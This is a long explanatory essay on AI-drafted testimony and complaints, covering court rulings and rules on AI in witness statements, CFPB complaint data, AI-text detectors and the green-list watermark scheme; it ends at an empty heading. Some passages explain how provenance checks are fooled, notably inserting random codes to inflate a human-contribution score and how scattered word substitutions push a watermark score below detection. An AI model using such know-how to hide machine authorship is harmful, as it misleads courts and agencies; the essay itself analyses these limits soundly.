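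According to Jones, some news outlets had lent the allegations credibility before the post was exposed as fake. In *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*, a Pixel Envy blogger describes being shocked that so many people shared a post with no evidence behind it. The blogger wrote that there was already ample proof that gig companies underpay and endanger their workers, and that believing a fake would only create confusion about these documented failures.

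## A doubtful character reference and the court rules on AI-drafted testimony

Casey Newton had to find out whether his source worked for Uber. A court usually knows who signed a document but has to decide whether the words express what that person knows. An Australian judge faced this problem in 2024 in *DPP v Khan*, over a letter praising an offender's character.

### The reference for Majad Khan

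Majad Khan and two accomplices arranged to buy e-cigarettes for $63,600 on Facebook Marketplace. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, Khan drove off with the goods while an accomplice handed the seller envelopes of paper made to look like cash. Khan pleaded guilty to obtaining property by deception. At his sentencing in the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory, he relied on several character references, one of which Justice David Mossop found odd.

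The character reference was supposedly written by Khan's brother. The writer claimed to have known Khan "both personally and professionally for an extended period" and dwelt on his love of cleaning, citing his "strong aversion to disorder", his "proactive attitude towards cleaning" and his habit of keeping streets and driveways clean. Mossop would have expected a brother to mention the relationship. He accepted that Khan might care about cleanliness, but thought such repetitive, unspecific praise strongly suggested the use of a large language model. Khan's counsel said the brother had used computer translation instead.

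The style alone was not strong evidence against that explanation. People copied vague praise from templates long before chatbots, and a judge who doesn't know how often honest references read like this one cannot say how much the style proves. The failure to mention the family relationship was stronger evidence, because a translation program would normally have kept the words "my brother" if the original contained them. But the brother could have followed a template in his own language. Mossop concluded only that the language was "consistent with" an AI-generated document.

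Mossop did not need to be sure that a model had written the reference, because his objection was about weight. A reference helps a sentencing judge because someone who knows the offender vouches for what they have seen. If a model wrote this one, the brother might have supplied the remarks about cleaning, or the model might have expanded one word in his instructions into a paragraph. Mossop could not tell which facts and opinions were the brother's, so he could not decide what weight, if any, to give them. He also thought computer translation was undesirable, because it may lose subtleties in the original.

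The Australian firm Meridian Lawyers takes the judgment to mean that references probably written with a chatbot deserve very little weight. Mossop also told lawyers to find out how a referee had prepared a letter before giving it to the court. That is sensible, since a doubtful reference hurts the offender, who may have had no part in writing it. Khan received a suspended sentence of 21 months and 15 days and a $6,000 fine. It is unclear whether a better letter would have reduced the penalty.

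### The ban in New South Wales

Later that year, the neighbouring state's highest court made a rule to address similar concerns. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) contains Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025. The practice note bans using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit (a sworn written statement), a witness statement or a character reference. It also bans using it for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's evidence. Each of these documents must state that its maker did not use generative AI in these ways.

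The ban does not cover software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes speech or helps with formatting. In exceptional cases a judge may permit generative AI for an attachment to a statement, but the note contains no such exception for the statement itself. People without lawyers must follow the same rules.

Khan's brother might still not know what he was allowed to do, because the note as issued does not mention translation. A translation program need not add anything to what somebody wrote, but if the program is a language model, every English word the judge reads will come from the model.

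The accompanying guidelines for judges list "non-specific, repetitive language" among the red flags for AI use, along with invented case citations. An invented citation is strong evidence that something went wrong, much stronger than vague language. The guidelines treat any red flag only as a reason to make further inquiries.

### The Civil Justice Council's two reports

English civil courts had no rule about AI in witness statements, but they already required a statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. Practice Direction 57AC sets stricter rules for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear mainly commercial disputes. A lawyer may draft such a statement, but only from a record or notes of what the witness said, and must sign a certificate.

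The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on 17 February 2026. Its working group, led by the judge Sir Colin Birss, proposed that trial statements prepared with lawyers' help include a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". This closely follows the wording in New South Wales. Spell-checking, grammar correction and transcription would need no declaration. For statements used before trial, the group thought it enough for a named lawyer to take responsibility.

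The Bar Council, which represents barristers, supported the declaration and saw no principled reason to confine it to trials. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that AI should not change a witness's meaning, but wanted guidance instead of a rule. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* reports that the association warned of "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about how a statement was prepared. The association also pointed out that a witness may rely on emails or reports that AI helped write.

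By the summer the working group seemed less certain. In an update quoted in Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026), it recognised that many of the concerns were not new. It wanted to consider whether there were already enough safeguards, including cross-examination and the statement of truth, in which a witness confirms that the facts are true.

The final report, published on 29 October 2026, nevertheless recommended requiring witnesses of fact, who testify about events and not as experts, to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the group's aim of ensuring that "the evidence is given in their own words". The group stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI, not the use itself or the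 choice of tool.

Carolino (2026) explains in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the recommendation would not bar witnesses from using any particular tool, or require anyone to get the court's permission to use AI. Lawyers would not have to make the declaration for statements they prepare and sign themselves, unless they are giving evidence as witnesses of fact. They also would not have to declare AI use in written arguments, because they are already professionally responsible for their contents.

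The group did not settle what people without lawyers should do, which was outside its remit. In the interim report it called this a particularly difficult problem. Such people will inevitably use AI, which can help them get justice. A declaration could warn the court of possible errors, but they might ignore the requirement to make one. The Bar Council thought any ban should apply equally to them. The final report recommended that the council and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee urgently consider guidance for them.

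These recommendations are not yet rules. The final report called on the rule committee to introduce a new practice direction, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Judges can act sooner in their own cases. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported such an instruction on 9 November, in line with the final report's separate recommendation on experts. An expert may properly rely on AI if the other side can examine how they used it, but a witness of fact is there to report what they themselves know.

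### The argument for a declaration

The reasoning behind these proposals can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. A court needs a witness's own account of events, in the witness's own words as far as practicable.
2. A language model that writes or rephrases a statement can change that account without the witness noticing.
3. A judge who has only the finished statement cannot tell what the model changed.
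4. A declaration would prevent or expose enough of these changes to justify its cost.
5. The statement of truth and cross-examination would not do so on their own.
6. Therefore, courts should require a declaration.

The insistence on a witness's own words seems odd, because lawyers and police officers have always helped to write statements. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, point out that no rule expressly requires witnesses to write their own. Police officers write up accounts given over the phone and read them back, and lawyers help with drafts and suggest relevant matters that a witness has left out. The witness then reads or hears the result and signs it as true. Somebody who has a chatbot write up their notes, then checks and signs the text, seems to be doing much the same thing.

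The usual reply, that lawyers work under constraints, identifies a real difference. They owe duties to the court, and Practice Direction 57AC requires them to avoid leading questions and keep to their record of what the witness said. But such constraints have often failed. Police officers wrote down the disputed confessions of Timothy Evans and Patrick Molloy. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), an English judge struck out parts of a witness statement because they consisted of argument and commentary. The objection therefore doesn't show that AI drafting is harmless, only that a court with good reason to ask about a witness's chatbot also has good reason to ask about the witness's lawyer.

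### How AI can change an account

A model can distort a statement without inventing anything. In *R v Gibson* (2026), a police officer uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot to produce a personal statement for the offender's sentencing. The officer asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", told Copilot to aim for the higher category of harm in the sentencing guideline, and wanted readers to weep. Dolan and Hill report that the statement drew on what the victim had said, but that the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy and called the officer's conduct "deplorable".

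That officer wanted a longer sentence. Most witnesses who use a chatbot only want to write clearly, but it can still change their account. The models in van Nuenen's experiment added hindsight even when he told them to preserve the writer's voice. If "I saw the door open" becomes "I realised that someone had been inside", the witness may accept the new wording because they did come to believe it. The statement then contains a conclusion in place of the witness's original observation.

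AI can also make an account more accurate. Someone who writes badly, or in a second language, may leave out the order of events or choose the wrong word. If they answer a chatbot's questions about what they meant and it writes up their answers, the result may be closer to their memory than their own draft. A blanket ban on AI rephrasing would deny them that help, while a witness who can afford a solicitor could still have one reword the statement.

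The exemptions answer part of this objection. A witness who speaks better than they write can dictate a statement and let software transcribe it. A witness who writes in another language can give the court the original and a translation, so that anyone who doubts a sentence can check the witness's own words. The interim report suggested accepting publicly available machine translation if the witness names the tool and the other side can check the result. The Bar Council wanted a technical study first, to test how well such tools handle nuance and different languages. If Khan's brother had submitted his original letter, Mossop could have asked an interpreter whether he had really written so much about cleaning.

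These measures would not help someone whose spoken English is also poor but who wants to testify in English. Such a witness may seem confused or evasive when they are only struggling with the language. Courts should be careful, since fluent English is not evidence of honesty. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a House of Lords committee in June 2026 that many judges found AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers more helpful and easier to digest. But submissions are arguments, which a judge can assess without knowing who thought of them, whereas testimony depends on what a particular person saw and remembers.

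### Whether a judge can find the changes afterwards

*Godwin v Godwin* (2026) shows how little a finished statement reveals about its drafting. Two brothers disagreed over how to lay their father to rest. The defendant brother and his former wife both acknowledged in their statements that they had had limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation from a "digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT. According to the law firm CMS, both claimed that they had written the first drafts themselves and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged a single word.

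The court did not have the drafts, so Judge Klein could not check this. He saw no good reason for two capable people to use ChatGPT when Word has a spelling and grammar checker. He also thought "digital assistant" was an unusual name for an AI tool, and could not rule out that ChatGPT had contributed the phrase. Because he could not be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words, he treated their evidence cautiously.

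The two witnesses said ChatGPT had corrected spelling and grammar, which is close to what the rules in New South Wales and the interim report allow. They lost credibility because they could not show that it had done nothing more. The original drafts would have settled much of the doubt. In *Gibson*, the Court of Appeal could compare the statement with the victim's interview. The sentencing judge had relied only on two facts, that the offender wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The court confirmed that she had said both in the interview, and held that the statement had not increased the sentence.

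A judge therefore cannot find the changes from the final text alone, but the remedy need not be a declaration. Witnesses could keep their first draft and the record of their chat, and produce them if somebody raises a serious doubt. The New South Wales court already has a similar rule for experts. Those who get permission to use generative AI must normally attach a record of their prompts. The interim report acknowledged that AI-drafted statements could mislead if there were no duty to keep records of interviews with witnesses. A judge would learn more from these records than from a signed declaration, although handing them over could expose private matters or confidential discussions with a lawyer.

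### What a declaration would cover and who would sign it falsely

The phrase "generated or influenced its substantive content" is hard to apply. Suppose a witness writes, "He come at me and I fell." Changing "come" to "came" corrects the grammar. Changing the sentence to "He came at me, causing me to fall" adds a claim about cause. Changing it to "He came towards me and I fell" falls between the two. That version sounds less aggressive than the original, and two honest people could disagree about whether it altered the substance.

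The Bar Council said a declaration should prevent AI from putting a statement into words that are not the witness's, and from adding factual claims that the witness would not have made unprompted. The final report's wording fits the second of these harms better. A witness could have ChatGPT replace every sentence without changing a fact, and truthfully declare that it had not influenced the substance. The interim wording, which covered rephrasing, more directly served the group's stated aim of keeping the evidence in the witness's own words.

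On the other hand, "influenced" covers a witness who asks a chatbot what a good statement should mention and then writes every word personally, which a ban on AI-generated text would miss. If the chatbot suggests that victims in such cases often felt threatened, the witness may add that they felt threatened too. The suggestion resembles a leading question from a lawyer. The new practice direction would need worked examples of cases like these so that witnesses know what it forbids.

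A false declaration is hard to detect, and some false ones would be honest mistakes, since Baumler and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how much of an edited AI draft is in their own style. AI-text detectors cannot settle whether a declaration is true either, for reasons litigators know from AI-drafted complaints. The witnesses in *Godwin* volunteered that they had used a tool, and others might conclude from their treatment that it is safer to say nothing.

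A declaration can still be useful if it changes what people do before they sign. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 witnesses would have a chatbot rewrite their statement. If the new rule leads 20 of them to write it themselves, five to admit using AI and five to sign falsely, then 95 witnesses sign and only about one declaration in twenty is false. If all 30 sign falsely, the declaration only makes the statements look more trustworthy than they are. Nobody yet knows which case is more realistic. That probably depends on whether lawyers explain the rule early, since many people who ask a chatbot to tidy their statement don't know it could matter.

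### What cross-examination can recover

In an English civil trial, a witness's written statement normally serves as their main testimony. The judge may not hear the witness describe events without a prepared text until the other side's lawyer cross-examines them.

An engineer's witness statement might say, "I became aware that management had suppressed adverse test results." A reader cannot tell from this what she saw. A cross-examiner can ask which results she means, how she learned of them and who was present. She might answer that she saw one figure change between two drafts, that a colleague told her a manager had ordered it, and that she assumed the same had happened to other tests. The judge can then weigh separately what she saw, what she was told and what she assumed, and may believe that she saw the figure change even though her original sentence claimed too much.

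Questioning can also bring out doubts that a rewrite removed. If the engineer is only fairly sure of a date, she can say so. If the statement contains an expression she would never normally use, she can explain it or admit that she does not know what it means. The cross-examiner can also ask how she prepared the statement, and a declaration makes that easier. None of this requires the judge to decide whether a sentence sounds like AI.

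But a witness can also rehearse with a chatbot. In *R v FGD* (2026), the complainant in a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court had AI-generated documents on their phone that included mock cross-examination questions with suggested answers. Recorder James Hay, the trial judge, treated this as coaching and stopped the case. English law lets others familiarise a witness with court procedure but forbids them to rehearse the witness's evidence. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* warns that AI-generated chronologies and practice questions may change how a witness remembers events. Cross-examination cannot easily correct an altered memory, because the witness sincerely believes it and will repeat it.

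The Court of Appeal agreed that witnesses should not prepare in this way, but reversed Hay's decision and ordered a retrial. The police had recorded the complainant's main account soon after the complaint, long before any use of AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. Lady Justice May said that people usually coach witnesses in private and nobody can establish later what they suggested. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) quotes her remark that everything the AI "coach" provided "was fully recorded and could be placed in its entirety before the jury". Jurors could compare the suggested answers with what the complainant said in court. But the court warned that AI use could expose complainants in sexual cases to a wider and more intrusive search of their online activity.

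The case for a declaration is weakest where a court has both cross-examination and an early record, because together they recover much of what rewriting obscures. It is stronger where a judge decides on written evidence alone. Many statements support applications before trial, and their makers never give evidence in person. Yet the interim report proposed no declaration for these statements, and the Bar Council was right to object. Character references are another example, since a sentencing judge often has only the letter. In *Khan*, Mossop would have learned more from a few questions to the brother about when and where he had seen Majad cleaning than from any amount of attention to the prose.

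## AI-drafted complaints and the detectors used to identify them

An agency that receives thousands of complaints a day has to decide how to handle most of them from the text alone, whereas a judge who doubts a witness statement can question the witness. Chatbots have made complaints much easier to write. The best evidence on this comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards consumers' complaints to banks, debt collectors and credit reporting companies and expects a reply, usually within 15 days.

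### Whether AI caused the rise in complaints

In *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, Chen (2026) writes that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had risen fivefold by September 2026 because AI helped ordinary people file them, but doesn't say when the rise began. The bureau's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, 1,657,600 in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. American Default's *CFPB Consumer Complaint Volume*, which tracks the bureau's public database, gives 662,917 for May 2026. That is nearly five times the monthly average for 2023, so a fivefold rise since then is believable.

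The claim about its cause is much weaker. Chen attributes that claim to research by Chris Schmitz, who studies AI and government. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand for public services that officials or reputable outside sources had blamed on AI. They warn that their method supports no causal or quantitative claims, and that some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Complaints to the CFPB had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021.

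The bureau instead blames "bad actors". Its report says that language models and AI agents "empower" them to flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. But the report does not estimate how many complaints AI wrote, and its totals leave out duplicates that the bureau or the companies identified. In 2025, companies returned about 470,000 complaints, roughly 8 percent of those the bureau had sent them, because they suspected fraud. One national credit reporting agency made more than 90 percent of these returns. That agency may receive more fraudulent complaints than its rivals, or it may be quicker to allege fraud.

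The same report lists other causes. About 88 percent of the 2025 complaints were about credit or consumer reporting, where credit repair companies charge people to dispute entries on their credit reports and social media personalities encourage followers to dispute theirs. More people complained, more of them came back, and they filed more complaints per visit. The form lets someone complain about up to four companies at once, so 6.6 million complaints came from far fewer than 6.6 million people. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* also mentions a scam that spread on TikTok in 2025. It quotes Marcia Tal, who runs a data analytics firm, as saying that the surge had several causes at once and that generative AI made it harder to separate real complaints from fraud.

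The CFPB's explanation also suits the companies that people complain about. Frank on Fraud's *CFPB Cracks Down On Credit Washing As Complaints Soar* reports that credit bureau trade groups had campaigned for years against the complaint portal, arguing that AI bots and credit repair companies had overrun it. Consumers must now click through three pages of disclaimers and instructions before they reach the form. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in the group's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the CFPB should be making it easier to get help.

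### How many complaints AI helped to write

In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 whose writers had agreed to publish their accounts. The detector scored each complaint from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted it as "Likely-AI" only if it scored at least 99. Almost no complaints reached that score before ChatGPT's release, but by March 2024, 9.8 percent did.

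The true share could have been higher, because such a strict threshold misses some AI text. If the detector caught 70 percent of the AI-written complaints and wrongly flagged almost none of the others, the true share in March 2024 was about 14 percent. People who let the bureau publish their accounts may also differ from those who don't.

Even so, the estimate limits how much of the early growth AI can explain. If AI had written 9.8 percent of all complaints in 2023, and none of those people would otherwise have complained, AI would account for about 162,000 complaints, or a quarter of the increase since 2021. AI may well have contributed more to the much larger increases of 2024 and 2025, but almost all of that growth came after the study's data end.

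Measuring the share of AI-drafted complaints in later years may become impossible. Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reports that the bureau plans to stop publishing the narratives, saying they are one-sided. Outside researchers would then have no text to analyse, while the bureau could go on blaming AI for the volume of complaints.

### Whether AI-assisted complaints succeed more often

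Shin and colleagues found that, among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief, such as a refund or a corrected credit report, in response to 49.3 percent of the Likely-AI complaints and 39.9 percent of those that scored 5 or below.

People who use chatbots may differ from people who don't, so the comparison alone does not show that AI helped. The researchers therefore looked at how many households in each complainant's postal area had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. If neither affects a company's decision in any other way, researchers can use the differences between areas to estimate the effect of AI. They estimated that AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

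That is a strong assumption, since areas with more immigrants or better internet access differ in many other ways. In its favour, neither immigrant share nor internet access predicted relief in the years before ChatGPT. The analysis also suggested that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief.

Experiments support the result. Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. They asked 301 people to imagine handling complaints and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to offer compensation. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher. A second group, who had worked in finance, responded similarly. In a third experiment, the edited and unedited versions were equally long and the advantage fell to 0.17 points, so some of the benefit may have come from length.

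These readers gave more to people who wrote better about the same facts. Polished writing was already a poor guide to merit, and the chatbot let more people benefit from it. Readers may stop rewarding polish once everyone has it, as employers on Freelancer.com did with tailored applications. News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) reports that fewer people are getting relief, but the cuts at the bureau may explain that better than any change in how companies read complaints.

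### What an intake officer can still check

Intake officers read complaints first and decide where to send them. A reference to the right law used to suggest to them that the complainant had taken advice or was prepared to fight. CustomerSure, a customer feedback company, writes that statutes and regulators' codes used to appear months into a dispute, if at all, and now appear in the second paragraph of the first email. Matt Thundercliffe, who heads complaints at the landlord Beyond Housing, told the company that many more complaints now cite specific legislation. Meanwhile, the share his team upholds has fallen.

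Length has also become unreliable. Schmitz and colleagues found that some letters in cases before German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision.

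The loss of tone as a cue may do the most harm to people with serious complaints. A chatbot can make a frightened employee sound calm and a dispute over a parking charge sound like a scandal, so an officer who sorts complaints by how urgent they feel will misjudge both serious and minor ones.

Checkable details are more useful. In an invented example, a laboratory employee's complaint says, "Management has engaged in a sustained pattern of suppressing adverse safety findings, in breach of its regulatory obligations." An officer can do little with that sentence, whoever wrote it. Suppose the complaint said instead, "The test log for 3 March showed 14 failures, and the report we sent the customer on 10 March showed two." The officer can ask for the log and the report, find out who had access to them, and ask the employee how she came to compare them. A chatbot can invent dates and numbers as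 easily as general accusations, but the officer can check the dates and numbers against the company's records.

A wrong detail in a complaint is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it used to be, because a chatbot may have supplied it. The ombudsman service has seen complaints that rely on invented laws, and the people who sent them may have believed those laws were real. An officer who finds such a mistake should ask the complainant about it before deciding that they are lying.

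In *Understanding Risks Of Employees' AI-Drafted Complaints*, the lawyer Rebecca Foxwell argues that workplace investigators must adapt their practices as more employees draft complaints with AI, so that investigations stay fair, thorough and grounded in fact. One sensible change would be to ask employees for their own account before discussing the draft. A chatbot may turn "my manager stopped inviting me to meetings" into an allegation of retaliation, which has a specific legal meaning that the employee may not have intended. Even if the employer disproves retaliation, the manager may still have behaved improperly.

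Lawyers who work on the False Claims Act describe whistleblowers using AI to find cases as well as write complaints. This US law lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of any money recovered. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that whistleblowers are using AI to search public data for possible cases, and that the resulting flood of complaints exposes more companies to potentially false allegations. A detailed complaint may therefore come from someone who has never worked at the company, so an official needs to ask how the person knows each fact. A billing pattern in public data may be a good reason to investigate, but it can have innocent explanations that an insider would recognise.

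### How AI-text detectors work

Some organisations try to identify AI-drafted documents, usually with an AI-text detector. Unlike a watermark check, a detector relies only on the wording. Its developer collects many texts by people and many by language models, then trains a program to tell them apart. The program learns which combinations of words and sentence patterns are more common in the AI texts. It may do badly on kinds of writing or new models that its training examples didn't include.

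A detector gives each new text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text is treated as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more AI-written text. Shin and colleagues got more false positives when they tried lower thresholds of 80 and 70.

A detector score of 99 doesn't mean that a model wrote 99 percent of the words. The share of complaints with that score that are AI-written depends partly on how common AI writing is among all the complaints, so it may not be 99 percent either.

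Shin and colleagues checked their detector against another commercial one, and the two agreed 94.1 percent of the time. This offers limited reassurance if AI text is rare, because two detectors that both flag very few complaints will agree on most of them. Two programs that each flagged 5 percent of complaints at random would agree on about 90 percent of them.

The complaints from before ChatGPT are a better test because almost nobody could have used a language model to write them. The detector flagged very few, and nearly all of those flags must have been wrong. This is good evidence that its false-positive rate on ordinary complaints is low, at least at the strictest threshold. It does not show how many AI-written complaints the detector missed, or how it would perform now that people have spent years reading, and perhaps imitating, chatbots' prose.

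A detector with a low average false-positive rate can also have a high rate for a particular group. In 2023 James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are long out of date, but the risk remains. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 80 of 8,000 complaints written without AI, or 1 percent, and 400 of the 8,000 are by people writing in a second language. If half of the wrong flags fall on those 400 complaints, the false-positive rate is 10 percent for second-language writers and about 0.5 percent for everyone else.

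Second-language writers may also receive more correct flags. Shin and colleagues found that AI use rose first in areas where more people spoke another language at home. An agency that gave flagged complaints less attention would disadvantage these people even if the detector made no mistakes.

### When a person and a model both wrote the text

Many complaints will be people's own drafts that a chatbot has polished. Even Claude Fable 5.2 missed some texts of this kind in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

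For such texts, a yes-or-no answer is often less useful than an estimate of how much the person contributed. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, tested a recent method for estimating this. It uses a language model to measure how surprising the final text is, first without the person's prompt and then with it:

human contribution = 1 − (surprise with the prompt / surprise without the prompt)

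If the text has a surprise of 100 without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 0.6. The score is based on the idea that if a prompt makes the text much easier to predict, it must have supplied much of the text's information.

Amin and colleagues defeated the method by adding eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to a prompt and telling the model to include them in a news article. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but almost certain with it, so the method credits the human heavily for it even though it adds nothing to the story. The same articles by one model averaged 85 percent human when the evaluator was given the whole prompt, and 15 percent when it was given the prompt without the codes. A version of the method that needs no prompt also gave higher scores to articles containing the codes.

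This weakness matters for complaints, which are full of account numbers, amounts and case references. A real account number may be the most useful thing a complainant contributes, so it deserves some credit, but an invented one would get about as much.

Better scoring cannot solve the whole problem, because the evaluator cannot see whether the person pasted in a prompt that another chatbot wrote. Amin and colleagues conclude that determining how much a person contributed requires evidence of how they produced the text, such as a record of earlier drafts.

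### The Pangram dispute in Texas

In November 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that US Justice Department lawyers had used the detector Pangram against defence lawyers in a federal court in Texas (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Lawyers Used AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*, 2026). The defendant faced charges of lying about his citizenship and of registering and voting illegally, and a jury convicted him on two of three counts. The government ran several defence filings through Pangram, submitted the results as exhibits and told the court that the case had "turned into defense by ChatGPT".

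Some of the defence's filings disclosed, as the court requires, that a generative AI tool had helped to prepare parts of them, so no detector was needed to show that the defence had used AI. The dispute was about how much the lawyers had contributed. Pangram's results on that point were mixed and did not show that AI had written the filings in full.

The government argued that most of the text Pangram had not flagged was quoted from cases, evidence and other people's statements, and concluded that the defence team had written "virtually nothing of substance". The first point is reasonable, because quotations can make a document look more human without showing that its author did any work. But the conclusion doesn't follow. A lawyer can choose an argument, find the evidence for it and have a chatbot write the paragraph, and Pangram would assess only the chatbot's wording.

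One of the defence lawyers, Mario Herrera, said he had reviewed and edited the AI-assisted passages. He said that he and his colleague Nicole Knox had used AI because Knox had a medical emergency and he had to prepare for trial in four days. He added that Pangram cannot determine who wrote a document or whether its legal arguments are correct, and that the government had not identified any false citations.

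Judge Mark Pittman was nevertheless "disturbed" by the filings, which he considered clearly AI-generated. He also found their arguments "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless". That criticism is more serious than the one about AI use. A judge can reach it by reading the arguments and checking the law, whereas a high Pangram score does not show whether an argument is sound.

### What a flag means among 10,000 complaints

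A court can closely examine a handful of disputed filings, but an agency that ran a detector on every complaint would have to accept the detector's errors. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 complaints are AI-drafted, and that a detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 1,900 complaints correctly and 80 wrongly, so about 4 percent of its 1,980 flags would be mistakes. It would also miss 100 AI-drafted complaints.

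The proportion of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common AI drafting is. In the table, the detection rate stays at 95 percent and the other two figures vary.

| AI-drafted complaints among 10,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,900 | 80 | 4% |
| 200 | 1% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
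| 200 | 5% | 190 | 490 | 72% |

If only 200 complaints are AI-drafted, as could easily happen in an office where few people use chatbots, about a third of the same detector's flags are wrong. When there are many complaints, even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong flags. If four fifths of the CFPB's complaints in 2025 had been written without AI, a rate of 1 percent would have produced about 53,000.

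Errors on this scale may be acceptable in research. In the first row, the detector flags 19.8 percent of complaints when the true figure is 20 percent, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. That makes it good for estimating the share of AI-drafted complaints, but rejecting any one complaint because the detector flagged it would still be unfair.

A correct flag does not show that a complaint is false. If a laboratory employee has a chatbot write her complaint about 14 failures, a detector may well flag it, but only the test log can show whether the failures happened. The flag would be evidence against her only if false complaints were more likely than true ones to be AI-drafted, which nobody has established. Honest people also use chatbots to save time, to write in a second language or to hide their style from an employer. Companies gave relief more often for complaints that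 Shin and colleagues classified as Likely-AI, but this doesn't show that those complaints were truer, since the experiments suggest that readers reward good presentation. At most, a flag gives an officer a reason to ask the complainant to confirm the dates, figures and laws, in case the chatbot got them wrong.

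## SynthID-Text and the watermarking of AI writing

AI-text detectors can only estimate from general habits of wording whether a model was involved. The company that runs the model can detect its text more reliably by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that it can recognise later. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. In August 2026 European law began to require AI companies to make generated text detectable, and watermarks spread to Claude and ChatGPT.

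### The green-list scheme

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple way to leave a trace in those picks. A secret key and the preceding word determine a "green list" of words, and the program adds a small bonus to the score of every word on the list.

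Suppose a model is about to finish the sentence "The weather today was cold and", and "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. If only "grey" is on the green list and the bonus doubles its weight, the model will write "grey" two times in three. The list changes with the preceding word, so after a different word it may favour "overcast" instead. A reader doesn't notice, because either word is natural.

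Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. If a fraction g of the vocabulary is green, T words of unmarked text should contain about gT green words by chance. The checker calculates how far the actual count, G, exceeds that number:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The denominator is the standard deviation, roughly how much the count varies by chance. With g = 0.5, an unmarked 200-word text should have about 100 green words, give or take 7. If it has 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text scores above 4 about three times in 100,000.

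If somebody replaces half the words with unmarked ones, the 100 surviving words include about 65 green ones and the 100 new words about 50. The expected count is then 115, and z falls to about 2.1. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 60 times, which is too often to justify accusing anyone. A longer text can make up for the loss. An 800-word text edited in the same way would have about 460 green words, which would bring z back to 4.2.

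That calculation overstates how well the watermark survives, because replacing a word also changes the list for the word after it. If the replacements are scattered at random, only about a quarter of the words are original and still follow their original neighbour, and z drops to about 1.1. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a later variant that keeps one list throughout. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), a fixed list survives editing better but is easier for an outsider to work out.

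Repetition can cause false positives. If a complaint uses "terms and conditions" 30 times, and "conditions" happens to be on the green list after "and", a naive count records 30 green words from a single chance assignment. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), which examines seven text watermarks, counts each combination of a word and its context only once when it tests the green-list scheme. Even then, the stated error rate depends on the assumption that the lists for different contexts are independent.

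### How SynthID-Text works

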